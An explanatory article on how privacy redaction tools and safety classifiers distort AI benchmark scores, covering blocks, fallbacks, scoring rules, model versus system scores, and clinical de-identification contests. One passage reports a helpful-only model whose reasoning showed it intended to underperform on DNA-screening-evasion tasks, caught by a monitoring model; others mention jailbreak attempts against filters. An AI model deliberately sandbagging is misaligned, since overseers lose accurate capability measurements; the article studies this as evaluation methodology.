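# How Privacy and Safety Filters Distort AI Evaluations, and How to Check for It

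## Where filters act in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it many inputs, scoring each response by a rule, and combining the scores into a number. Developers use these numbers to track and compare models, and buyers use them to choose one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines the usual terms. A task, or test item, is one problem with defined criteria for success. A grader is the program, model or person that scores the response. The transcript is the complete record of an attempt, and the harness is the software that runs the items, stores the transcripts and adds up the results.

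Other software often runs between the test and the model. Privacy filters protect privacy by redacting text, which means removing or replacing parts of it, such as names and telephone numbers. Safety filters are classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that run outside the model and inspect prompts or outputs to prevent misuse. They can block this text or reroute it to a different model. Both kinds of filter can change a test score as a side effect.

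### One test item from start to finish

A hypothetical test item uses the sample email from OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details. In the email, Maya Chen confirms that a product will launch on September 18, 2026, and quotes a project file number. The test question is "On what date does the product launch?"

A filter can damage a test item before any model sees it. A team may well run a redaction tool over real emails before putting them in a test. In OpenAI's demonstration, Privacy Filter replaces the names, the email address and the telephone number with category labels. It also replaces the launch date with a label for private dates, and the file number with a label for account numbers. The text no longer contains the answer to the question, so a model that correctly replies that the date is missing scores zero.

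Suppose the date survives. The harness then sends the item to the model through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program calls another, and an input filter may check it on the way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a safeguarded task or when the model produces a harmful output. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that filters meant to stop work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons may also react to git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify saved versions of code. A programming question full of these hashes is therefore more likely to be blocked than one without them, regardless of its difficulty.

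Filters also differ between providers. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, had models play a guessing game over the opening paragraphs of up to 1,024 Wikipedia articles. The filter of Moonshot, a Chinese provider, rejected three of those paragraphs: one on a class of Taiwanese frigates, one on a purged Chinese intellectual and one on a Hong Kong activist. When all 1,024 paragraphs were in a single prompt, any one of these three was enough to get the whole request rejected. Potash replaced them with unused paragraphs for the affected models and recorded the change. This was a sensible fix, but it meant that those models were tested on a very slightly different set of paragraphs.

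An item that gets past the input filter reaches the model, which may answer well, answer badly or decline. An output filter can check the answer as the model writes it, and a block at this point may leave a partial response. Some systems then use fallback, which means answering a blocked request with a different, usually weaker, model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that, with fallback switched on, the API keeps the partial text and Claude Opus 4.8 continues from it. A grader that reads only the text will score the combined response as the work of one model.

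The harness then stores the exchange. Bricken and colleagues warn that if records are kept under the requested model's name, they name the wrong model whenever a fallback answered. Privacy tools may also run on stored records, and OpenAI offers Privacy Filter for logging and review as well as for training data. If such a tool cleans the transcript before grading, it replaces the correct answer "September 18, 2026" with a label that doesn't match the answer key, and the model loses the point. If the tool has cleaned the answer key too, the labels match, but any other date would leave the same label, so a model that answered "October 2" also gets the point.

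If the grader is a model behind an API, a filter may block the transcript before it reaches the grader, even if the tested model received the same material. An unfiltered model grader can also fail. In a small pilot of 54 responses, reported in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) gave a model grader the expected behaviour for every item, but the grader matched none of the author's labels on the responses that showed a safety risk.

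The last step is averaging the scores, which requires deciding what to do with items that have no proper answer. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on offensive content, removed blank responses before scoring and kept refusals under a separate label. However, *GMP* (2026), a benchmark on content moderation, found that refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly arrived as empty replies. *OutSafe-Bench*'s rule would remove those refusals but keep the ones phrased as an apology. *GMP* instead left models with many refusals out of its main analysis.

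### Counting a filter's mistakes

The same few measures describe the mistakes of redaction tools and safety filters. Suppose a set of test documents contains 200 details, 50 of which identify a person, and a redaction tool removes 60 of the 200.

| | Tool removed it | Tool left it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a person | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Identifies nobody | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

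Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Recall is the share of the details needing removal that the tool caught, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The 15 harmless details it removed are false positives. Someone responsible for privacy will worry most about the five identifiers the tool missed, but someone running a test also has to worry about the false positives, because any of them may have held the answer to a question.

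Good tools do much better than this invented one. On PII-Masking-300k, a public benchmark, OpenAI reports 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall for Privacy Filter. After correcting faulty labels in the benchmark, it reports 96.79% precision. Between three and six of every hundred removals are still wrong, and the percentage doesn't show which ones. This matters because needlessly masking a launch date can make a test item unusable, while masking a greeting does no harm.

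Developers knowingly accept some false positives from safety filters. Bricken and colleagues call the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 "deliberately conservative" and say that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Precision also depends on which requests the filter receives. In a test that contains no dangerous requests, every block is a false positive and precision is zero, however well the filter does on live traffic. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave 25 models logic puzzles buried in invented letters, receipts and logbooks, with settings such as a harbour, a hotel and a theatre. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts.

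### Refusals, blocks and technical failures

An item can go unanswered because the model declined (a refusal), because a safety filter stopped the request or the response (a block), or because of a technical failure, such as a dropped connection, an overloaded server, or a reply that hit its length limit. A refusal is evidence about the model, while a block is evidence about the filter and the product it belongs to. A technical failure is evidence about neither, and running the item again often fixes it.

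Two rows of Eisner's results show why the cause of missing answers matters. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 445 of the 600 items, and Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, answered 443. Their F1 scores for recovering the facts of the puzzles were also close, at 0.669 and 0.628. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.) But Sonnet lost 155 items to a content filter, while Kimi lost 157 to transport failures, meaning requests that never completed. A second attempt might well recover most of Kimi's missing items, but there is much less reason to expect it to recover Sonnet's. Eisner counts the causes in separate columns, because readers could not distinguish the two cases from the scores alone.

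APIs do not make the sorting easy. Anthropic's API returns a block as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", which it also uses when the model itself declines. Another field can name the filter that fired, but Bricken and colleagues note that it may be empty. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* reserves error codes in the 400s and 500s for requests that failed to process, so an evaluator who counts only errors will miss every block. In batch runs, Anthropic's documentation lists a refused request as "succeeded". Blocks from Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese provider, instead reached Potash as HTTP 400, a code that normally means a badly formed request. The format can also vary by language within one model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded DeepSeek declining English prompts in ordinary sentences, sometimes with an apology,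 but returning an error code for Chinese prompts.

Technical failures can also look like poor performance. In Potash's game, Gemini 3.8 Flash often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never finished its answer. Potash's program missed these cut-offs because it checked for the signal "max_tokens" in lower case, while Google's API sent it in capitals. The program then took stray questions such as "How many of those are there?" from the unfinished reasoning and played them as moves. On the largest games, Gemini won 0 of 8. Potash fixed the check and reran the games at a lower reasoning setting, and Gemini won 6.

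### One run, three scores

Even after identifying every cause, evaluators still have to turn the results into a percentage. On a 100-item test, for example, a model might answer 90 items and get 72 right. A safety filter might block the other 10, which then go to a fallback model that gets 6 right.

| Rule for the 10 blocked items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 72 / 100 | 72% |
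| Leave them out | 72 / 90 | 80% |
| Accept the fallback's answers | (72 + 6) / 100 | 78% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. A customer gets 72% accuracy without the fallback and 78% with it. The 80% describes the model only on the items that reached it. Without the filter, the model might have got anywhere from none to all of the ten missing items right, so its score on the full test lies between 72% and 82%. Reporting 80% as that score assumes the model would have got eight of those ten right.

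That assumption holds only if the blocked items are about as hard as the rest, but filters do not pick items at random. Eisner presented some puzzles in formal notation and others as prose. Claude Opus 5's filter blocked all 120 formal items but let some of the prose ones through. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 0.023 under a rule that counts all 600 items, and 0.91 to 1.00 under a rule that counts only the 14 it answered. The low score mostly reflects how many items were blocked, while the high one is based on the few that happened to get past a filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators of the earlier Claude Fable 5 chose different rules.

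A distortion of this sort is silent when the reported figure does not reveal it. This can happen even when the provider documents its filter and the log records every block, because a score of "80%" looks the same whether there were ten blocks or none. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, cautions that some faults in a test run do not show in aggregate statistics. It tells evaluators to state whether safeguards were on or off, and to keep the logs of both the model under test and any model used as a grader.

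### Which way the error runs

Filters don't always lower scores, so a published score isn't always a minimum. A capability test score can usually be treated as one, because a blocked item seldom earns a point, and Eisner marks the heavily blocked models' results as lower bounds.

In misuse tests, by contrast, a lower score is better. Suppose a model with no filter gives harmful responses to 20 of 100 prompts. A filter then stops 15 of those 20, along with 5 harmless responses, so users see 80 responses, 5 of them harmful. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), a study of where to place filters, defines two relevant rates. Harmful exposure divides the harmful responses shown by all conversations, which gives 5%. The harmful-response rate divides them by the responses shown, which gives 6.25%. Both rates describe the product accurately but make the model look safer than it is, since its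 own rate is 20%. If the filter instead stopped 20 harmless responses and no harmful ones, exposure would be 20%, the same as with no filter, but the harmful-response rate would rise to 25% even though the model had not changed.

A filter can also supply right answers. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, asked models whether posts on the social network Bluesky were rude, intolerant or threatening. The filter on Microsoft's Azure service flagged between 130 and 324 posts per test, depending on the model and the category. The researchers recorded each of these as a "yes" from the model, reasoning that the filter looks for much the same things as the test. This choice is defensible for a moderation task, but it means that part of GPT-5's apparent skill at spotting threats comes from Azure's filter. Google's filter flagged only one post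 across all three tests, so it had almost no effect on Gemini's results.

Redaction usually lowers scores because it removes information, but it can raise them when the information it removes is misleading. Eisner's puzzles, for example, include documents planted to support false conclusions. A redaction tool that masked the misleading name in one of these documents would make the puzzle easier.

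## Deciding whether to measure the model or the deployed system

A filter that lowers a score distorts it only if the score is supposed to describe the model. Someone choosing a product wants the score to include the filter's effects, because customers will get them too. Evaluators therefore have to decide what a score should describe before checking it for errors. A model score is measured with external safety filters off and shows what the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can do. A system score is measured on the product as users receive it, with filters and fallbacks on.

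The model and the deployed system perform similarly on most everyday tasks. Their results differ more in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where developers worry most about misuse and filter most heavily.

### One set of weights, two products

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners that defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. According to the technical report released with them, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights. Fable adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on frontier AI models, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier fires, Anthropic's apps pass the request to the most recent Claude Opus model, which in June was the weaker Opus 4.8. The API blocks the request unless the developer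 has turned on this fallback.

Anthropic says it tests Mythos 5 where it wants to know the underlying capabilities and Fable 5 where it wants to match the general user's experience, and that it notes which one it used. This rule doesn't settle in advance which tests get which version, so readers have to check each result. For example, according to a note under the card's main table of capability results, Fable's scores include fallback to Opus 4.8, and some are slightly lower than Mythos's for this reason. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding, Mythos scored 88% and Fable 84.3%. On ProgramBench, where the model has to rebuild a program from its compiled file, Anthropic gives no separate Fable score because the cyber classifiers block the core task.

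The gap is much wider in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because its requests fall back to that model. A chart in Anthropic's launch announcement instead shows Fable 5 making no progress on cyber tasks, because Anthropic had set the classifiers to block requests without falling back. Systems with the same weights therefore produced three very different results, all of them accurate. A system score for "Fable 5" means little unless the evaluator also reports the app or API used and the fallback setting.

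The name "Mythos" doesn't guarantee a model score either. The launch announcement describes Mythos 5 as having safeguards lifted "in some areas" and says some biology researchers will get a version with the biology and chemistry filters off but the cyber filters on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, repeats the June rule almost word for word. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one passage and "more permissive safeguards" in another. The first description probably refers to the version Anthropic tested in-house and the second to the one partners receive. An outside tester with special access should find out which classifiers are still running before calling the result a model score.

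### Dangerous capabilities and helpful-only models

Developers need model scores to decide how dangerous a model is. Testing with the filters on would lower the score, which could make the filters seem unnecessary. Filters also protect only against people who have to go through them. In June, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state attacker "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Fable 5's system score would not measure that risk. Researchers tracking progress between models also need model scores, because a stricter filter on the newer model could hide an improvement.

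Turning off the external filters may not be enough, because developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. A model that declines to answer questions about viruses scores badly whether or not it knows the answers. Developers therefore often run these tests on a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse.

Anthropic tested both versions of Mythos 5. It used an earlier helpful-only version for the automated tests on known biological weapons. Experts also probed that version for dangerous help, and teams used it in trials of how much it would help them plan an attack. Anthropic ran the automated tests relevant to novel weapons on the final Mythos 5, having found that these tests did not set off refusals. They involve tasks such as predicting how a genetic change affects a virus's shell. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help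 people with basic training to make known weapons, so it applied the protections meant for a model that would. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

Two facts in the card make these tests weaker evidence about the model that Anthropic released. Anthropic notes in a footnote that it did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable, but the two versions differed in age as well as in training, and either difference could have changed the scores. Anthropic could have checked by giving both versions the tests that don't provoke refusals. Matching scores would have given readers more reason to trust the helpful-only results on the other tests.

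Anthropic also admits that the helpful-only version sometimes still considered refusing or doing less than its best. Anthropic looked for this in 2,440 test transcripts, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher read the nine that scored above a low cutoff. Eight of those came from the helpful-only version. In six of the eight, it considered refusing but went ahead. In the other two, the task was to design DNA fragments that would evade the safety screening of DNA orders, and the model's reasoning showed that it intended not to try too hard.

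Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small. The hesitation did not lead to refusals or clearly worse work, and several of the most important tests involved nothing harmful enough to provoke it. It appeared in eight of 1,700 transcripts, less than half a percent. But this check detects reluctance only if the model writes it down and another Claude model notices it. A helpful-only score is probably closer to the model's full ability than an ordinary score, but it is still safest to treat it as a minimum.

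Outside testers face the same choice between versions. Anthropic gives them models with the harmlessness training, without it, or both versions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the new model's cyber capabilities and separately tried to break through Fable 5's filters. Such tests show which capabilities the filters have to contain and how well the filters do so.

### What buyers and misuse estimates need

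Buyers need the deployed system's score, because the model's score can badly mislead them. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, but Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 on most requests related to biology and chemistry. A laboratory that bought Fable 5 because of the drug-design result would have got Opus 4.8 for much of its work.

Averages don't help such a buyer much. Anthropic says that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involve a fallback, and that in the rest Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. For a company that mostly writes reports and ordinary software, either score is probably accurate enough. A biology laboratory could have a fallback rate many times higher, so it should run the test on its own kind of work.

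Estimates of misuse also need a system score, since most people who might misuse a product have to use it with its filters on. But an ordinary benchmark run isn't enough, because a serious attacker would try to disguise the request. Anthropic notes that the cyber tests in which Fable 5 made no progress did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, so they only show what happens when someone asks openly for help with an attack. Anthropic separately offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the filters on almost any request, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. AISI, however, made progress towards one in a short initial test. The zero on the chart is therefore fair for undisguised requests but too low for skilled, persistent attackers.

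### Unreachable products and moving targets

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* presents the standard objection to each score. A score without the classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't access, while one that includes them may go out of date because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

The first objection is a good reason not to sell a product on its model score, but a weaker reason not to measure the model at all. Some people did have access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 gives nearly the same results in sessions that trigger no classifier. Someone who stole the weights would not need a public version. The more serious problem is that independent evaluators couldn't test Mythos 5 in June because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Outsiders had to rely on model scores from Anthropic and the testers it had chosen.

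Plenty of evidence supports the second objection. Two days after the release, Anthropic changed its safeguard on frontier AI development to trigger a fallback to an Opus model, and revised the system card to match. It also temporarily suspended access to both models. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false positives from the newest cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the company now allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities. A score can change even if Fable and its filters stay the same, because the apps fall back to the most recent Opus model, and a new Opus release can change the answers to rerouted questions.

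System scores are still useful, because customers use the same changing system. But a system score needs a date, and it goes out of date faster than a model score. A buyer reading a June score in December should ask for a new run or do one.

OpenAI and the nonprofit ARC Prize had a similar argument over API settings. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI said its model beat Anthropic's once it ran with the latest API and two more settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings available to every API user, but not software built for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal, but thought this was acceptable if testers clearly reported settings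 and costs.

ARC Prize's testing policy now allows two conditions on ARC-AGI-3. One uses the same minimal interface for every provider, and the other uses the provider's own tools for managing long conversations. ARC Prize reports the results separately because the two "answer different evaluation questions". Evaluators could handle safety filters in the same way, by reporting labelled scores with and without the filters instead of one blended score. They would need access to an unfiltered version, which only the developer can grant.

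### Secret tests and data retention

ARC Prize at first couldn't publish a verified score of either kind for Fable 5 because Anthropic stored user data as a safety measure. From June 9, Anthropic kept all prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Anthropic said it would not train on the data, would log all human access to it, and would delete it after 30 days, except in rare cases such as flagged content or legal duties.

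ARC Prize depends on keeping its questions secret, because a developer that had them could train a model on the answers. It requires a zero-data-retention agreement with every provider it tests, and acknowledges that some questions may still leak. In June it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, and said it would post results if it could test without handing over the questions. This was reasonable. Anthropic's promise not to train on the data covered the main danger, but ARC Prize had no obvious way to check that Anthropic was keeping the promise, and a leak would have damaged a test it uses to compare many developers.

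ARC Prize's *Results* has since listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. It also lists Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, with a score of 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3 for Fable 5.2. The date beside Fable 5 is June 9, its launch date, but the tests can't have run that day if ARC Prize refused to run them at launch.

Anthropic had also loosened its policy by then. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes complaints from banks, healthcare providers and law firms that could not let a supplier store their data. In September, Anthropic began allowing eligible customers to use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. It also announced a replacement system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. In August, OpenAI had announced its own system for safety monitoring without retention.

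The 30-day rule is still the default. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it covers every Fable and Mythos model from 5 to 5.2 "unless expressly authorized by Anthropic". ARC Prize still requires zero retention, so it probably received an exemption, though its results list doesn't give the data terms. A less prominent evaluator may not get an exemption. It could then accept retention and retire the questions after one use, or test only on public questions, which models may already have seen in training.

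Hospitals and banks that want to test a model on confidential records can remove the identifying details first, but doing so can distort the results.

### Matching the score to the decision

| Decision | Score needed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the model, and what filters does it need? | Model score from a helpful-only version | Whether that version performs like the final model on harmless tasks |
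| How much better is this model than the last one? | Model scores for both | Whether any filters were still on |
| Should an organization buy this product? | System score on its own kind of work | The date, the app or API, and the fallback setting |
| How much could someone misuse the product? | System score | Whether testers tried to evade the filters |
| How much useful work does the filter block? | Both scores on the same items | Whether anything else differed between the runs |

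## Checking a redaction tool before it is used on test data

Before hospitals share patients' notes with outsiders for research or to test an AI model, they usually have to de-identify the notes by finding and concealing details that could identify a person. Researchers have compared software that does this in public contests since 2006, so much of the evidence on what redaction tools get wrong comes from medicine. The contests' scores reflect both the identifiers a tool misses and the harmless text it removes, but not how much that text matters. Someone preparing test data also needs to know whether the tool removes text that the test depends on.

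### The shared tasks

In a shared task, organizers give several teams the same data and score their software against the same answer key. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification* (Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits, 2007) describes the first shared task for clinical notes, which a US research project called i2b2 ran in 2006. It used 889 discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when patients leave hospital. Teams trained their systems on 669 of them, and the organizers tested the systems on the other 220.

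The US health privacy law, HIPAA, lists the kinds of detail that hospitals must remove. These records contained six of them: patients' names, locations, dates, ID numbers, telephone numbers and ages above 90. The organizers added the names of doctors and hospitals. They replaced each of these details with an invented one, such as "Valtawnprinceel Community Memorial Hospital". They also named some of the invented people after diseases and treatments, to test whether the software could tell a person's name from a medical term.

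Token scoring checks each word or number separately, while entity scoring gives credit only if the software marks a whole detail exactly. One system marked only the last three words of "Ingree and Ot of Weamanshy Medical Center", which earned credit for three of seven tokens but none under entity scoring. Every system scored lower by entity than by token.

The 2014 task, run by i2b2 with UTHealth, used 1,304 records, with several for each patient. Details that are harmless in one record can identify someone when combined with details from another, so the organizers widened the list of what to remove. Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer (2018), in *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives*, count seven main categories, including professions, and 25 subcategories. According to *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, the 2014 rules also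 required removing all years, which the 2006 rules had left in. A tool that removes "1997" is therefore correct under the 2014 rules but not under the 2006 rules. If a test question asks when an illness began, a tool that follows the 2014 rules may delete the answer.

In 2016 a third task, CEGS N-GRID, used 1,000 psychiatric notes, which contain more personal detail than most medical records. In the first part, teams ran their existing systems, unmodified, on the new notes. In the second, they trained systems on notes of the same kind.

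| Task | Best F1 | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, discharge summaries | above 0.98 | Seven teams took part |
| 2014, several records per patient | 0.964 | Three of ten teams above 0.90, seven above 0.75 |
| 2016, existing systems unchanged | 0.80 | Fifth 0.53, seventh 0.19 |
| 2016, systems trained on similar notes | 0.91 | Tenth 0.72 |

F1 combines precision and recall. The tasks used different categories and scoring rules, so small differences between the rows mean little. The two 2016 rows are the most useful for anyone choosing a tool, because they cover the same kind of notes. A team from the Harbin Institute of Technology came first both times, and its score rose from 0.80 to 0.91 once it could train on psychiatric notes. Most users of an off-the-shelf tool are in the same position as the team when it scored 0.80, because their tool has not been trained on their kind of text.

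Uzuner and colleagues had expected this problem. Nearly all the patients in the 2006 records appeared with titles, as "Mr. Smith" or "Ms. Jane Doe", and never as "Bill", so software could score well by looking for titles. Stubbs, Kotfila and Uzuner (2015) reported the 2014 results in *Automated systems for the de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* and concluded that de-identification was "not yet a solved problem". People make mistakes too. Stubbs and Uzuner found that the annotators who prepared the 2014 data averaged a token-level F1 of only 0.927 against the final answer key.

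Organizers have run similar tasks in other languages, including a 2012 task on made-up Japanese reports and the 2019 MEDDOCAN task on Spanish clinical cases.

### Why recall comes first

Missing a name can expose a patient, and nobody can take the name back once outsiders have the file, while removing a word needlessly usually just makes the notes less useful. Uzuner and colleagues note that people in the field generally care more about recall than precision, but they weighted the two equally because there was no agreed figure for how much more recall should count.

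Some researchers instead use an F2 score, which favours recall. For precision P and recall R, the F2 score is 5PR / (4P + R). Suppose one tool catches every identifier but half of its removals are mistakes, while another makes no mistaken removals but misses half the identifiers. Both have an F1 of 0.67, but the first has an F2 of 0.83 and the second 0.56. That ranking makes sense for a hospital about to publish its records, but the second tool would do no damage to the content of a test.

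The rule for matching removals to the answer key can also favour recall. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* (Heider and Meystre, 2024) scored names with a "fully contained" rule, which counts a removal as correct if it covers the whole identifier, even if it also takes some of the surrounding text. This makes sense for privacy because none of the identifier leaks. But in 2006 one system marked "Cardiac Surgical" as part of a hospital's name. The rule would count this as correct, although the reader would no longer know which department treated the patient.

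Heider and Meystre ran six free tools on the data from all three i2b2-style tasks and on 728 notes from their own university. No tool was best everywhere. CliniDeID and Philter had higher recall than precision, by an average of 6.9 and 11.2 points, while MIST's precision was 20.2 points above its recall. An evaluator who has to send records to an outside company will probably want CliniDeID or Philter. If the records stay inside the hospital, or the recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone, a more precise tool might be better.

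### What accuracy hides

The standard scores penalize every mistaken removal equally, so a tool loses as many points for deleting the name of a drug as for deleting "the". Accuracy, the share of all tokens that the tool handled correctly, can also mislead because most tokens in a medical note identify nobody. In the 2006 test records, only 7,749 of 141,372 tokens were identifiers, so a tool that removed nothing would have been 94.5% accurate.

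*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare et al., 2025) reviewed studies that used large language models for de-identification and found two that reported only accuracy. The other results were hard to compare. Two other studies tested GPT-4 on records from the i2b2 tasks with no worked examples in the prompt, and one reported an F1 of 0.99 while the other reported 0.58.

Aghakasiri and colleagues then ran their own comparison on two sets of records. The first was 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a large public collection of hospital records. These were already de-identified, so the researchers filled the gaps with realistic fake details for the tools to find. The second was 204 private letters referring patients to rheumatologists. Some of these were scanned or handwritten, and the text came from character-recognition software and contained its errors. A computer scientist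 and a physician marked the patients' details by hand. They did not count the names of doctors and clinics as identifiers.

The tools included Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft; Deidentify, which combines a neural network with hand-written rules; and a version of ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. The researchers also tried ClinicalBERT and Presidio together, and adjusted some tools to fit the records. They tested several prompts for Llama 3.3, a general-purpose language model from Meta, and used the one with the highest recall, which contained one example.

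| Records | Tool | Identifiers removed | Identifiers missed | Harmless tokens removed | Harmless tokens kept | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Presidio | 5,508 | 1,772 | 26,544 | 120,245 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Letters | Presidio, adjusted | 5,039 | 2,241 | 13,477 | 133,312 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Letters | ClinicalBERT | 6,806 | 474 | 27,397 | 119,392 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
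| Letters | ClinicalBERT + Presidio | 6,996 | 284 | 29,609 | 117,180 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Letters | Deidentify, adjusted | 6,117 | 1,163 | 18,485 | 128,304 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Letters | Llama 3.3 | 7,214 | 66 | 2,404 | 144,385 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| MIMIC-III | Presidio | 113,716 | 28,252 | 216,510 | 2,688,543 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| MIMIC-III | Presidio, adjusted | 106,739 | 34,674 | 21,988 | 2,881,778 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
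| MIMIC-III | ClinicalBERT | 134,831 | 7,137 | 16,532 | 2,888,521 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MIMIC-III | Deidentify | 118,047 | 23,921 | 31,381 | 2,873,672 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| MIMIC-III | Llama 3.3 | 133,107 | 8,861 | 50,158 | 2,854,895 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The first row shows how misleading accuracy can be. Presidio removed 32,052 tokens from the letters, of which 5,508 were identifiers, so its precision was 0.17 and about five out of six removals were mistakes. It removed 26,544 of the 146,789 harmless tokens, or 18%. Yet its accuracy was 0.82, because it handled 125,753 of the 154,069 tokens correctly. A tool that removed nothing would have scored 0.95, better than seven of the eight setups the researchers tried on the letters.

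Specificity, the share of harmless text that a tool keeps, is a better guide for test data. Presidio kept 82% of the harmless text in the letters, and Llama kept 98%. *De-identification of Address, Date, and Alphanumeric Identifiers*, a study from the US National Library of Medicine, reported about 99% for the library's own tool on 3,093 clinical reports. At that rate, the tool would still remove about 15 harmless tokens from a 1,500-token discharge summary.

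ClinicalBERT's precision fell from 0.89 on MIMIC-III to 0.20 on the letters. At least two things suggest this exaggerates how badly it did. Its developers had trained it on MIMIC-III, which may have raised the first score. It had also learned to remove all names, but the answer key for the letters labeled doctors' names as harmless. When Aghakasiri and colleagues counted doctors and clinics as identifiers in a subset of 100 letters, its precision was 0.49, still far below 0.89. A hospital that chose ClinicalBERT because of its MIMIC-III score could lose much more of its own text than it expected.

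*A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* points out that most research on these tools has used records from a single institution, so published scores seldom show how a tool will do elsewhere. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that the F1 scores of Deidentify, ClinicalBERT and Llama dropped by 5% to 25% as documents got longer, so a tool that passes a check on short notes may do worse on a test made of long case histories.

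### How much of the lost text mattered

Aghakasiri and colleagues randomly sampled 500 mistaken removals for each of three tools on each set of records to see what the tools had wrongly removed. A computer scientist and a physician sorted these removals by whether they changed clinical information. Deleting a dose counts as a change, as does deleting "stop" from "stop smoking". Physicians then rated a change as high severity if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

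The last column below is a rough estimate of the damage to the whole set of records, calculated by multiplying the share found in each sample by the tool's total number of mistaken removals.

| Records | Tool | Clinically relevant, out of 500 | High severity | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Deidentify, adjusted | 22 | 15 | 810 |
| Letters | ClinicalBERT + Presidio | 14 | 10 | 830 |
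| Letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 430 |
| MIMIC-III | Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 27,900 |
| MIMIC-III | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 8,700 |
| MIMIC-III | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 25,300 |

Llama probably damaged around two clinically relevant tokens per letter, about half as many as the other tools. It made far fewer mistakes than they did, although a larger share of its mistakes affected clinical information (18%, compared with 3% or 4% for the others). The sample counts alone therefore make it look like the worst tool for the letters. Most of the other tools' mistakes on the letters involved details of doctors and clinics, which few medical questions depend on.

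The ranking on MIMIC-III is less certain. ClinicalBERT did by far the least damage according to the estimates, but in a smaller set of passages that the researchers labelled by hand, it had altered 37 passages and Llama had altered 10. On the letters, Llama did the least damage according to both the estimates and the hand labels. In each of the six samples, physicians rated at least two-thirds of the clinically relevant changes as high in severity.

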